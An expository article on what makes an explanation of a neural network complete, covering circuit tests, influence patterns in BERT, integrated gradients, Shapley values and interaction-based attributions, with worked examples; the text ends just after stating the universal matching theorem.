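# Completeness of neural network explanations: which influential patterns an explanation must capture

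## What would it mean for an explanation of a neural network to be complete?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, its parameters, which a training procedure adjusts until the program does well on examples. No programmer writes the steps a trained network follows to reach its output, so people have to work out afterwards why it gave a particular answer. The result is an explanation, such as a ranking of the input words that mattered or a diagram of the internal parts that produced the answer. Every explanation leaves out most of the network, but a complete one includes everything that matters to the computation.

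Such gaps are hard to see from the explanation alone. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, describes an analysis that finds the part of a language model that retrieves facts about Paris. Even if this finding is correct, it doesn't show whether that part retrieves the facts alone or jointly with other parts.

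### The Mary and John sentence

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) provides an example using GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. A language model reads text as words and word pieces, called tokens, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, for being the next token. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the sensible next word is "Mary".

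An explanation needs a single number to explain, called the quantity of interest. Here it is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 sentences of this form, the difference averages 3.56, and the correct name has the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It has twelve layers. Each layer contains twelve attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. All these parts read from a shared vector of numbers, the residual stream, and add their outputs back to it. Leaving aside some rescaling steps, Barez and colleagues write the stream after layer ℓ as

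$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where h₀ encodes the input tokens and the two terms in the sum are what the heads and the MLP of layer k added.

A network's computational graph has a node for each part of the network and an edge for each route by which one part's output reaches another. A component is any unit of this graph that an explanation can include, whether a neuron, an attention head, a connection, or a learned feature. A learned feature is a pattern of activity across many neurons that represents one concept and that an auxiliary network has learned to pick out. A circuit is a subgraph proposed as the part responsible for a behaviour, such as preferring "Mary", and its complement is everything outside it.

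The usual way to find out whether a component matters is to ablate it, or knock it out, which means running the network with the component's output replaced by a value that carries no information about the particular input. The effect of the ablation is the resulting change in the quantity of interest. This effect depends on the replacement value. Wang and colleagues got noisy results when they set the output to zero, perhaps because later components rely on its average value. They instead used the output's average over sentences of the same template that contained three unrelated names, which removes information about which name occurred twice but preserves information about the grammar.

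An attribution divides credit for the output without necessarily removing anything. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines it as a list of numbers, one for each input feature's contribution to the output relative to a baseline. The baseline is an input that stands for absence, such as a black image. In the running case, an attribution would give every token, including "Mary" and "store", a positive or negative share of the logit difference. Researchers also compute attributions for internal components.

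### Between the full listing and the one-line summary

*Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) describes two competing goals. Interpretability means describing the network in terms simple and familiar enough for a person to understand. Completeness means describing the network's operation accurately, and an explanation is more complete when it lets someone anticipate the network's behaviour in more situations.

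A perfectly complete explanation is always available, they point out: reveal every mathematical operation and every parameter. For GPT-2 small that means about 124 million numbers and the arithmetic that combines them. A very patient reader could compute the preference for "Mary" from this listing to any number of decimal places and have no better idea of where it came from. (Image classifiers are no easier. Gilpin and colleagues count 50 million parameters in one called ResNet, and ten billion operations for each image.)

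The opposite extreme is the one-line summary that the network picks the name that has occurred only once. It is easy to understand and gives the right answer for ordinary sentences of this type. But it doesn't let us predict how large the logit difference will be, what the network will do when both names occur twice in a passage, or what would happen if some attention head stopped working.

Researchers who score explanations only by asking people will come to favour simplified explanations, because people prefer simple descriptions. Gilpin and colleagues call it unethical to win trust with a simplified description whose limitations the users cannot understand. They advise letting explanations grow more detailed even if they become harder to read, and judging a method along the whole curve from maximum interpretability to maximum completeness, since a single point on it proves little. LIME,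 for example, explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the network's behaviour near one input. Researchers can count the terms in that model, measure how closely it agrees with the network, and compare methods on both numbers. DeepRED, which converts a network into a decision tree, agrees very closely with the network but can produce quite large trees.

Some explanations don't predict the network's output, so it is less obvious how to measure their completeness. One example is a heat map that highlights the sensitive regions of an image. As a substitute task, Gilpin and colleagues suggest covering the image patch by patch, recording which patches change the output most, and checking the map against that record. A map could match the record perfectly and still not let a reader predict what the network will do with the next image.

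### Every factor, or every possible answer

In their survey *Analysis of Explainers of Black Box Deep Neural Networks for Computer Vision*, Buhrmester, Münch and Arens (2019) define a complete explanation as one that records all possible factors from the input to the output of a model. They conclude that explainers have to concentrate on the most important factors, because nobody could understand a complete record of a model with millions of parameters. That is sensible, but it leaves the difficulty of deciding which factors are important. They also call an explanation compact when it has a finite number of aspects. This definition is odder, because it makes a printout of all 144 million parameters of the image classifier VGG-19 compact, whereas most other authors use the word for small explanations.

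AlRegib and Prabhushankar (2022), in *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks*, define a complete explanation as one that can answer questions about any class to which the classifier assigns a probability. They reject the requirement that an explanation cover all the network's parameters. The questions take three forms: why this class, what if this class were absent, and why this class rather than that one. For a picture of a bullmastiff and a cat, a complete explanation should be able to answer "Why Bullmastiff, rather than a Bluejay?" even though the picture contains no bird.

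Their argument starts from a classifier with two classes, whose probabilities sum to one. They split each probability into two parts, one associated with the features used for that class and the other with the features not used, then match the resulting terms to the three forms of question. The argument doesn't require an account of the steps between input and output, and they get all three answers from variants of a single heat-map method.

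Still, the definition shows, as the "all factors" version does not, that an explanation can be complete for its quantity of interest without being complete for the network. In GPT-2 small, each of about 50,000 tokens is a class, but the logit difference compares only two of them. The network gives the right name an average probability of only 49%, and very little of the rest goes to the wrong name. An explanation could therefore fully account for the preference for "Mary" over "John" without explaining why the network also gives probability to "the" or "her".

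The first definition concerns the model's internal workings, and the second concerns its outputs. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of 361 papers on explanation methods, makes a similar distinction. Reasoning-completeness is the extent to which an explanation describes the model's internal dynamics. Output-completeness is the extent to which it covers the model's output, for instance by agreeing with its predictions. The one-line summary about Mary and John has a good deal of output-completeness on ordinary sentences and almost no reasoning-completeness.

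### The whole truth and nothing but the truth

The same review uses two courtroom phrases to distinguish completeness from correctness, which many authors call faithfulness. A correct explanation contains "nothing but the truth", while a complete one contains "the whole truth". An explanation can therefore be correct and still leave out much of the truth.

In research on circuits, faithfulness refers more specifically to how closely a circuit reproduces the network's behaviour when everything outside the circuit is ablated. A faithful circuit can still be incomplete, even though it contains enough to do the task. Wang and colleagues show this with a toy network in which two identical routes, A and B, each work out the answer, and the network gives that answer if either route finds it. A circuit made of route A alone is perfectly faithful, but it omits half of what the network was doing. A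 person who relied on it would wrongly expect the behaviour to stop when route A breaks.

Researchers use the word "completeness" in different ways. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, defines a "completeness test" that replaces the variables outside the explanation with baseline values and checks that the behaviour survives. Wang and colleagues call this experiment faithfulness. Barez and colleagues call it sufficiency, and reserve completeness for how much of the behaviour the identified components account for. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of 362 works that propose ways to score explanations, groups correctness and completeness under fidelity, as conceptually distinct properties that are hard to evaluate separately. Readers therefore have to check which experiment supports a claim that a circuit is complete.

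### Five tests that share a name

Most technical uses of "completeness" come down to one of five tests:

- *Additive completeness*: the contributions in an attribution sum exactly to the difference between the output on this input and the output on the baseline, as Sundararajan and colleagues require.
- *Concept completeness*: one can predict the network's output from the explanation's concept scores alone, a property that Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, turned into a score.
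- *Knockout completeness*: circuit and network stay alike when experimenters remove the same components from both, which is the criterion of Wang and colleagues.
- *The complement test*: the behaviour disappears when experimenters ablate the circuit and leave the rest of the network running, as in *Sparse Transformer* (2026).
- *The error-node test*: in a graph built from learned features, little of the influence on the output flows through error nodes, which hold whatever the features failed to reproduce.

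These tests give different results on the network with two routes. Suppose an explanation names route A and ignores route B, and the output is 1 when the network finds the answer and 0 when it doesn't. An attribution that gives A the entire credit of 1 adds up correctly. The explanation also passes on concept completeness, because the two routes always agree and so A's value predicts the output perfectly. But it fails knockout completeness by the widest possible margin, because when A is removed from both circuit and network, the circuit's output drops to 0 while B keeps the network's output at 1. It fails the complement test for the same reason. Whether route B shows up in the error nodes depends on how the analyst built the graph. If the learned features could not reproduce B, it ends up in an error node, where at least its size is visible.

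Papers also differ on whether a high or low completeness score is better. Yeh and colleagues give a score of 1 to a set of concepts that recovers all of the network's accuracy and 0 to a set that does no better than chance. *Sparse Transformer* reports an 11-neuron circuit for predicting the token "eat" with a faithfulness of 0.95 and a completeness of 0.2. Here 0 would be ideal, because the score of 0.2 means that the network still gives "eat" a fifth of its original probability when those 11 neurons are set to zero.

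A perfect result on one test does not replace the others. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) includes an exact decomposition but classes it as an accounting identity that does not test faithfulness. Its further checks follow the criteria of Wang and colleagues and include a second sense of completeness, namely whether the chosen components still work on prompts that were not used to choose them.

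## Which patterns in a network count as influential?

All of these tests require a definition of influence, because completeness is undefined without one. Suppose that knocking out one attention head in GPT-2 small lowers the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" by 2, knocking out another lowers it by 0.01, and knocking out a third raises it by 0.5. An explanation that lists only the first head is complete for someone who ignores tiny effects and cares only about what helps the right answer. It is incomplete for someone who also counts tiny effects or heads that hurt the right answer. Defining influence takes several decisions, each of which can change which parts belong in the explanation.

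### The question and the inputs

Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, proposed a measure called distributional influence that leaves most of these decisions open as settings. The user picks a quantity of interest, a distribution of inputs to average over, and a layer at which to cut the network in two. The part below the cut, h, turns an input x into the layer's activations z. The part above it, g, turns z into the quantity of interest. The influence of unit j in that layer is then

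$$\chi_j(f,P)=\int \left.\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}\right|_{h(x)} P(x)\,dx$$

where f is the two parts run together and P(x) is the weight on each input. In words: nudge unit j a little, note how fast the quantity of interest changes, and average that rate over the inputs.

The units that count as most influential for an image can change with the quantity of interest. Leino and colleagues gave VGG16, an image classifier, a photograph of a sports car. When the quantity of interest was the score for "sports car", the two most influential units in a middle layer corresponded to the wheel and the side of the car. When it was the score for "sports car" minus the score for "convertible", the most influential unit corresponded to the hard roof.

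A unit's measured influence also depends on which inputs are averaged over. Averaging over one picture gives the ordinary gradient at that picture, while averaging over all pictures of a class gives what is common to them. Leino and colleagues switched units off in order of influence and measured how much the class score fell. In a layer near the output, a ranking averaged over the whole class did almost as well as a separate ranking for each picture. With pixels, the averaged ranking did noticeably worse, which is unsurprising because the same object looks different from one photograph to the next.

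In language models, researchers must also choose a second input, the counterfactual, because they usually measure a component's effect by giving it the value it would have had on another input. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, warn that the counterfactual largely defines the task. One of their sentences has Nick and John at a car dealership and ends "Nick offered a nail to". One counterfactual changes the second "Nick" to "Bob", so that no name occurs twice. Another changes Nick to Max and John to Fred throughout, so that the first person named still makes the offer. A component that carries only the position of the repeated name scores zero with the Max-and-Fred counterfactual, because its value is the same as on the original sentence, but it could score very high with the Bob counterfactual.

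### Which parts, and what kind of change

The size of an explanation depends heavily on the kind of component it lists. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject ("The parents are", "The parent is"). An MLP first computes a long list of activations, applying a nonlinear function to each, and then mixes them into an output vector. Circuits built from the activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from entries of the output vector. Arora and colleagues suspect that the activations are the more natural units because the nonlinear function acts on them one by one. The scoring method also mattered. When they replaced integrated gradients with RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect results on faithfulness and on the complement test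 (which they call completeness).

Scoring methods differ mainly in the size of the change they consider. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while an ablation makes a large one, so the two can give very different scores. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) describe a connection whose gradient is near zero at its current value, even though switching to its counterfactual value changes the output a great deal. Integrated gradients partly fix this by averaging the gradient at points between the two values.

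The gradient can also overestimate an input's effect. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an attention head multiplies a query by a key, and both depend on the same input. If the input is 3 and the two weights are 4 and 5, the query is 12, the key is 15 and the product is 180. Setting the input to zero lowers the product by 180. But the gradient estimate is 3 × (4 × 15 + 12 × 5) = 360, because it counts the input once through the query and again through the key.

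Interventions don't always settle such disagreements, because intervening on one component at a time can be just as misleading. Edin and colleagues consider an attention head that reads two positions with equal weight, both holding the same value. Suppressing either position shifts its weight to the other and leaves the output unchanged, but suppressing both changes the output. They found cases like this in every input they examined. In their view, whether to measure the single or the joint effect depends on the causal question, and the joint effect is the right one if the change under study would affect both positions.

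Mueller and colleagues found that exact interventions don't reliably produce the best circuits. On the Mary-and-John task in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, circuits chosen by intervening on each connection separately had an average distance of 0.49 from the network's behaviour, where 0 is a perfect match. Circuits chosen with an integrated-gradients estimate averaged 0.02. This may be partly because the exact method is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples.

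### From components to patterns

All of these measures score one component or connection at a time. That shows where influence passes but not the route it takes from a given word to the answer. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, extended distributional influence to routes. BERT is a transformer that Google released in 2018, and it predicts a masked word from the words on both sides. In "the author that the guard likes is young", with the verb masked, their quantity of interest q is the logit of "is" minus the logit of "are". The influence of an input word x is

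$$g(x;q,\mathcal D)=\mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal D(x)}\,\frac{\partial q(f(z))}{\partial z}$$

where the distribution 𝒟 is uniform along a straight line from a baseline to the word. They used the vector for the mask token as the baseline, on the grounds that it is a word with no information.

A path is a chain of directly connected nodes, and its influence is the product of the derivatives along the chain, averaged over 𝒟. In *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020) ranked every path in an older, recurrent type of network, where a single path carried most of the subject's effect on the verb. BERT has far too many paths to rank them all. For a ten-word sentence, there are at least a million if the nodes are only the word vectors at each layer, and at least 10¹¹ if attention heads are also nodes.

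A pattern gets around the counting problem by naming only some of the nodes. It is a sequence of nodes π, and it stands for the set γ(π) of all paths that pass through those nodes in order, whatever they do in between. Its influence is the sum over those paths:

$$\mathcal I(x,\pi)=\sum_{p\in\gamma(\pi)}\mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal D(x)}\prod_i\frac{\partial p_i(z)}{\partial p_{i-1}(z)}=\mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal D(x)}\prod_i\frac{\partial \pi_i(z)}{\partial \pi_{i-1}(z)}$$

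The second equality is the chain rule, and it makes the method practical. If three paths lead from the source to a named node and four lead from there to the target, twelve paths pass through the node. The sum of their twelve products equals the sum over the three paths multiplied by the sum over the four. Each of these sums is the derivative of one node with respect to another, which standard software computes without listing any paths.

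### The search on four nodes

Lu and colleagues find patterns with a greedy procedure called guided pattern refinement. It starts with a pattern that contains only the source and the target, and so covers every path between them. Then, layer by layer, it tries adding each node to the pattern and keeps the one that gives the highest pattern influence.

An example graph has a source s, a target t and two nodes a and b between them. The derivatives along its connections are 2 from s to a, −1 from s to b, 1 from a to b, 1 from a to t, and 2 from b to t. These connections form three paths from s to t.

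| Path | Product of derivatives | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| s → a → t | 2 × 1 | 2 |
| s → a → b → t | 2 × 1 × 2 | 4 |
| s → b → t | −1 × 2 | −2 |

The starting pattern [s, t] has an influence of 4, the sum of the last column. Inserting a leaves the two paths that pass through it, and their influences add up to 6. The chain rule gives the same number without the table: 2 × (1 + 1 × 2) = 6. Inserting b gives (−1 + 2 × 1) × 2 = 2, so the search keeps a. From a it can go through b, for an influence of 4, or directly to t, for an influence of 2. It selects b and ends with the single path s → a → b → t.

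That path has an influence of 4, the same as the total for the whole graph, because the two paths the search dropped have influences of 2 and −2, which cancel. Comparing the totals therefore would not show that anything is missing. Someone who knew only the surviving path would not expect cutting the connection from s to b to raise the total to 6.

The search can also miss the strongest path. Suppose that in a larger graph two paths through a have influences of 3 and 2, while two through b have influences of 6 and −2. The search picks a, because its paths total 5 and b's total 4, so it ends with the path of 3 and misses the path of 6. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure doesn't guarantee the best result. Dynamic programming could find the best path if they used the gradient at a single point, but not when they average over many points. They also drew 1,000 random alternatives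 for each of 100 word patterns, and the patterns from the search beat almost all of them. This is good evidence that the search does better than chance, but weaker evidence that it finds the best of a million paths.

### What the patterns in BERT held

The experiments by Lu and colleagues are small and old, but they are unusually useful for thinking about completeness because the paper reports both how much influence the patterns held and how well the network worked with only those patterns. The grammar experiments used a BERT with six layers and eight heads per layer, and 1,000 sentences for each of six subtasks. Four subtasks test subject-verb agreement when the sentence contains another noun, as with the author and the guard. The other two test reflexive pronouns, where the model chooses between "himself" and "themselves" or between "himself" and "herself". The sentiment experiments used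 a twelve-layer BERT and 220 short sentences from a standard collection.

Lu and colleagues ran the search for every input word. An embedding-level pattern consists of one word vector per layer. An attention-level pattern also includes, between each pair of consecutive vectors, either an attention head or the skip connection, which copies a vector to the next layer. They then kept only the nodes in patterns that start from positively influential words, set all other nodes to zero, and measured the accuracy of the remaining network.

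| Task | Full network | Embedding-level patterns | Attention-level patterns | Conductance | Positive influence held by embedding-level patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, object relative clause | .96 | .96 | .70 | .93 | .33 |
| Agreement, subject relative clause | 1.0 | .99 | .62 | .91 | .30 |
| Agreement, sentence complement | 1.0 | 1.0 | .56 | .88 | .27 |
| Agreement, prepositional phrase | 1.0 | .96 | .65 | .90 | .33 |
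| Reflexive, number | .83 | .98 | .78 | .71 | .31 |
| Reflexive, gender | .73 | .99 | .89 | .95 | .22 |
| Sentiment | .92 | .97 | .86 | .94 | .07 |

Conductance, the strongest baseline, picks a node in each layer by the influence that flows from the input through that node alone. The other baselines pick the same number of nodes at random, by attention weight, or by each node's own influence on the output. They scored between .47 and .71, compared with about .5 for guessing.

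Skip connections made up 75.4% of the nodes in the attention-level patterns, so an explanation based on attention weights alone would have missed most of them. In the sentences with object relative clauses, for example, skip connections kept the subject's influence at the subject's own position until one attention head in the last layer moved it to the blank. When Lu and colleagues replaced each skip connection with all the attention heads beside it, accuracy fell to roughly chance, even though this kept many more nodes.

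Near-perfect accuracy is no evidence that an explanation has captured most of the influence, as comparing the accuracies with the last column of the table shows. On subject-verb agreement, the embedding-level patterns held about a third of the positive influence and 3% to 9% of the paths, yet the remaining network was right at least 96% of the time. On sentiment, they held 7% of the influence and accuracy went up. The rest of the influence could still matter, because accuracy depends only on which of two words has the higher score. A logit difference could shrink from 3 to 0.1 without changing the accuracy. The ablation also kept nodes rather than paths, so the surviving nodes could still pass values along routes that cross from one word's pattern to another's. The ablated network could therefore use more paths than the influence figures count.

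### Better than the network it explains

The gender row is stranger, since the ablated network chose the right pronoun 99% of the time and the full network did so 73% of the time. The ablated network is an incomplete account of BERT because it is missing the part that produces the errors.

A typical sentence in the task is "some wizard who can dress our man can clean himself". The errors were concentrated in sentences with a masculine subject and a feminine noun between it and the pronoun, where the network was right 32% of the time, well below chance. It was right 80% of the time when the genders were reversed, 78% when both nouns were masculine, and 100% when both were feminine. Apparently the noun in between often leads the network to choose the wrong pronoun.

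Keeping only positive patterns removes the pull of words that favour the wrong answer. The quantity of interest is the logit of the correct word minus the logit of the wrong one, so a word has positive influence if it favours the correct answer. An intervening noun that favours the wrong pronoun has negative influence. Its pattern is therefore excluded, and the ablation zeroes every node in it that no positive pattern shares. Lu and colleagues also selected the patterns separately for each sentence, using the correct answer as part of the criterion. Selecting patterns this way will tend to correct a network's mistakes, and the rows for reflexive number and sentiment show smaller gains of the same kind.

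Leino and colleagues had seen something similar in VGG16, and presented it as a success. For each class, they kept the most influential units of one layer and discarded the rest. The full network recognised 14% of the chainsaws in their test and the reduced one recognised 71%, with no false alarms in either case. Choosing the most active units instead gave only 21%, so active units are not necessarily influential. They also kept some units with negative influence, but they chose how many of each kind to keep so that the network would recognise as many chainsaws as possible. The reduced network detects chainsaws well, but it doesn't explain why VGG16 misses 86% of them.

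Later work on circuits made the sign of the effect an explicit choice. Hanna and colleagues rank connections by absolute score. They note that taking the highest signed scores would give a better-performing circuit, at the price of discarding components that matter because they hurt performance. Mueller and colleagues observe that researchers had been using the word "faithfulness" for two different aims, and they split it into two scores. Both start from

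$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where m is the logit difference, C the circuit, N the full network and ∅ the network with everything ablated. The circuit performance ratio is the average of f over circuits of many sizes, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance is the average of |1 − f|, and 0 is best.

A circuit that matched the network exactly at every size would have a performance ratio of 1. On the Mary-and-John task in Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, the best method in the benchmark paper scored 3.20, and Edin and colleagues later reached 3.54. On average, the logits of these circuits favour the right name more than three times as strongly as the network's do. The gender result showed the same pattern in accuracy. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used the benchmark, suggests the distance measure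 for explaining the full algorithm, including unwanted behaviour.

Even a circuit that includes components of both signs may not match the network's output. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) studies sentences whose openings allow two grammatical readings, and its circuits include components that favour either one. The circuit's logit difference was 3.48 times the network's for one type of sentence and 0.20 times for another. Perhaps the components that were too weak to be included mostly pushed in one direction.

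### What survived, and where to stop

Much of Lu and colleagues' method is no longer used. Circuit researchers now mostly ablate with averages or counterfactual values instead of zeros. They also usually use a different graph, described in *Query Circuits* (2025), in which the nodes are attention heads and MLPs and each node connects directly to every later one. Skip connections are no longer nodes, because one direct connection replaces a chain of them. The 75.4% figure therefore depends partly on how Lu and colleagues represented BERT as a graph, but the finding that much of the influence bypasses attention does not.

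The idea of a pattern is still in use under other names. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how much one attention head affects the output through another, leaving all other components free to respond. The score therefore covers every route through both heads, including routes with other components in between, so it cannot show that the two heads communicate directly. This is close to a pattern with two named nodes, measured by intervention instead of by gradient.

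Finally, someone has to decide which effects are too small to count. Hanna and colleagues aimed for circuits with 1% to 2% of the connections that recover at least 85% of the network's performance. Mueller and colleagues avoid choosing a size by averaging over ten, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. That is fair for comparing methods, but a person who wants one explanation still has to pick a size. Many small effects can also add up to a large one. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections in the graph that Hanna and colleagues use. If each shifted the logit difference by 0.001 in the same direction, and the shifts were additive, the total shift would be about 32, roughly nine times the whole preference for "Mary" over "John".

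## Is it enough that the contributions add up to the output?

One way to keep small effects from getting lost is to require additive completeness, so that the contributions add up to the whole change in output. With F for the quantity of interest, x for the input, x′ for the baseline and aᵢ for the contribution of input i, this means that

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i = F(x)-F(x')$$

If the contributions must add up to the output, an attribution that gives "store" too little in the Mary-and-John sentence must give some other token too much. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property a sanity check that an attribution is "somewhat comprehensive in its accounting". They think it is clearly desirable when people use the network's output as a number, such as an estimated insurance premium.

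### Why integrated gradients add up

Plain gradients don't have this property. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers alone. This function equals x until x reaches 1, then stays at 1. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, the output changes by 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so x gets no credit for the change.

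Integrated gradients average the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiply by the distance the input has moved:

$$\text{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is 1/2 and the distance is 2, so x gets a contribution of 1, which is the whole change.

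The same thing happens for any network whose output is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere. To see why, write φ(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) for the output at each point on the line. By the chain rule, its slope is

$$\varphi'(\alpha)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives φ(1) − φ(0), which is F(x) − F(x′), on the left and the sum of the integrated gradients on the right. Any smooth path from the baseline to the input, straight or not, gives contributions with the same total, although the way that total is divided among the inputs can change.

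A computer approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the right value, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation network. They recommend comparing the total with the actual change in output and adding points if they don't match closely enough, so the property helps catch numerical errors. It also makes the contributions easy to read as shares. For a molecule that a network had classified as active against a protein, pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of the score and all other pairs together contributed −3%.

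### The same property under other names

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, can be computed for a network by switching the inputs from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time and noting how much the output changes at each switch. An input's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. Within any one order the changes add up to F(x) − F(x′), so the averages do as well. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) notes that economists call this property efficiency in cost sharing, which means dividing a bill among the people who ran it up.

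DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) introduced in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input. It passes the differences back through the network so that the contributions to a neuron sum to that neuron's difference, a property Shrikumar and colleagues call "summation-to-delta". *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) places DeepLIFT in a wider family of methods that write the output as a constant plus one contribution per input. Layer-wise relevance propagation, the subject of *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, has a conservation rule that requires the relevance scores in each layer, down to the pixels, to sum to the output f(x).

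None of these rules determines how to divide the total. A method that gave the entire change to the first word of every sentence would be additively complete. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore add further axioms. An input that the function doesn't depend on should get zero attribution, two networks that compute the same function should get the same attributions, and the attribution for a weighted sum of two networks should be the weighted sum of their attributions. They argue that only path methods satisfy them, and that the straight line is the only path that treats interchangeable inputs alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples to these uniqueness claims. Two of their repaired versions of the claims keep completeness and add a condition on how attributions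 respond when the function increases.

The axioms still allow different answers. For example, the function min(x₁, x₂) returns the smaller of two numbers, so its output rises by 1 between a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients give x₁ the whole change, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value gives each input 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. One of DeepLIFT's rules also gives everything to the smaller number. Shrikumar and colleagues think this can obscure that both inputs are relevant, so they added another rule that handles positive and negative contributions separately.

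### Three functions that the sums cannot tell apart

Even when everyone agrees on how to divide the output among the inputs, the division can hide what the function does. The simplest examples have two inputs, x and y, each either present (1) or absent (0). AND outputs 1 when both inputs are present, OR when at least one is, and XOR when exactly one is. Each has a formula that also covers values between 0 and 1, so it has a gradient.

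| Function | Formula | Output at (0,0) | (1,0) | (0,1) | (1,1) | Integrated gradients at (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | xy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| OR | x + y − xy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| XOR | x + y − 2xy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0 |

With a baseline of (0, 0), x and y both equal α along the line. The gradient with respect to x is α for AND, 1 − α for OR and 1 − 2α for XOR. These gradients average to 1/2, 1/2 and 0, and the averages for y are the same by symmetry.

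The contributions add up to the output in every case, but AND and OR have the same attribution. A person who sees "1/2, 1/2" can't tell whether removing x would eliminate the output, as it does for AND, or leave it unchanged, as it does for OR. The toy network with two identical routes behaves like OR, so giving each route half the credit wrongly suggests that removing one would halve the output.

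For XOR, both inputs get zero attribution, as if neither mattered, although removing either one changes the output from 0 to 1. Shapley values don't help, because they equal the integrated gradients for all three functions. In XOR, the input added first raises the output by 1 and the input added second lowers it by 1, so each input's contribution averages zero over the two orders.

This problem arises in language models even with ordinary sentences. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress" from a film review. Methods that score single words credit both "never" and "fails" for the positive verdict. But masking "never" leaves a sentence in which her acting fails to impress, and the verdict turns negative. "Fails" gets positive credit only because "never" precedes it. Sundararajan and colleagues concede in their conclusion that they had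 not addressed interactions between inputs or the network's logic.

### Interactions

An interaction is the effect that a set of inputs has jointly, beyond the effects of its smaller subsets. Let v(T) be the output when the inputs in T keep their values and all the others take their baseline values. The interaction of a set S is then an alternating sum over the subsets of S:

$$I(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T)$$

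Mathematicians know this as the Möbius transform. In game theory it is the Harsanyi dividend, after the economist John Harsanyi, who used it in 1963 to measure what a group of players achieves beyond its smaller groups. For the empty set, the formula gives the baseline output. For a single input, it gives the change when that input alone is present. For a pair, it gives

$$I(\{x,y\})=v(\{x,y\})-v(\{x\})-v(\{y\})+v(\varnothing)$$

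| Function | I({x}) | I({y}) | I({x,y}) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| XOR | 1 | 1 | −2 |

The three functions now look different. In AND, neither input has an effect alone, and the output comes entirely from the pair. In OR, either input is enough alone, and the pair's −1 corrects for double counting when both are on. In XOR, the pair's contribution cancels both single effects.

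Shapley values add up to the output, but they don't show which interactions produced it. Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, restate an old result that the Shapley value splits each interaction equally among its members. With the interactions above, x gets half of 1 for AND. For OR, it gets 1 plus half of −1, which is also 1/2. For XOR, it gets 1 plus half of −2, which is 0.

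### Matching every masked input

Ren, Li and colleagues belong to a group led by Quanshi Zhang at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which has built a whole theory of explanation on interactions. Its central result is the universal matching theorem. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ ways to mask some and keep the rest, and for every one of them the output is the sum of the interactions whose members are all still present:

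$$v(T)=\sum_{S\subseteq T} I(S)\qquad\text{for every } T\subseteq\{1,\dots,n\}$$

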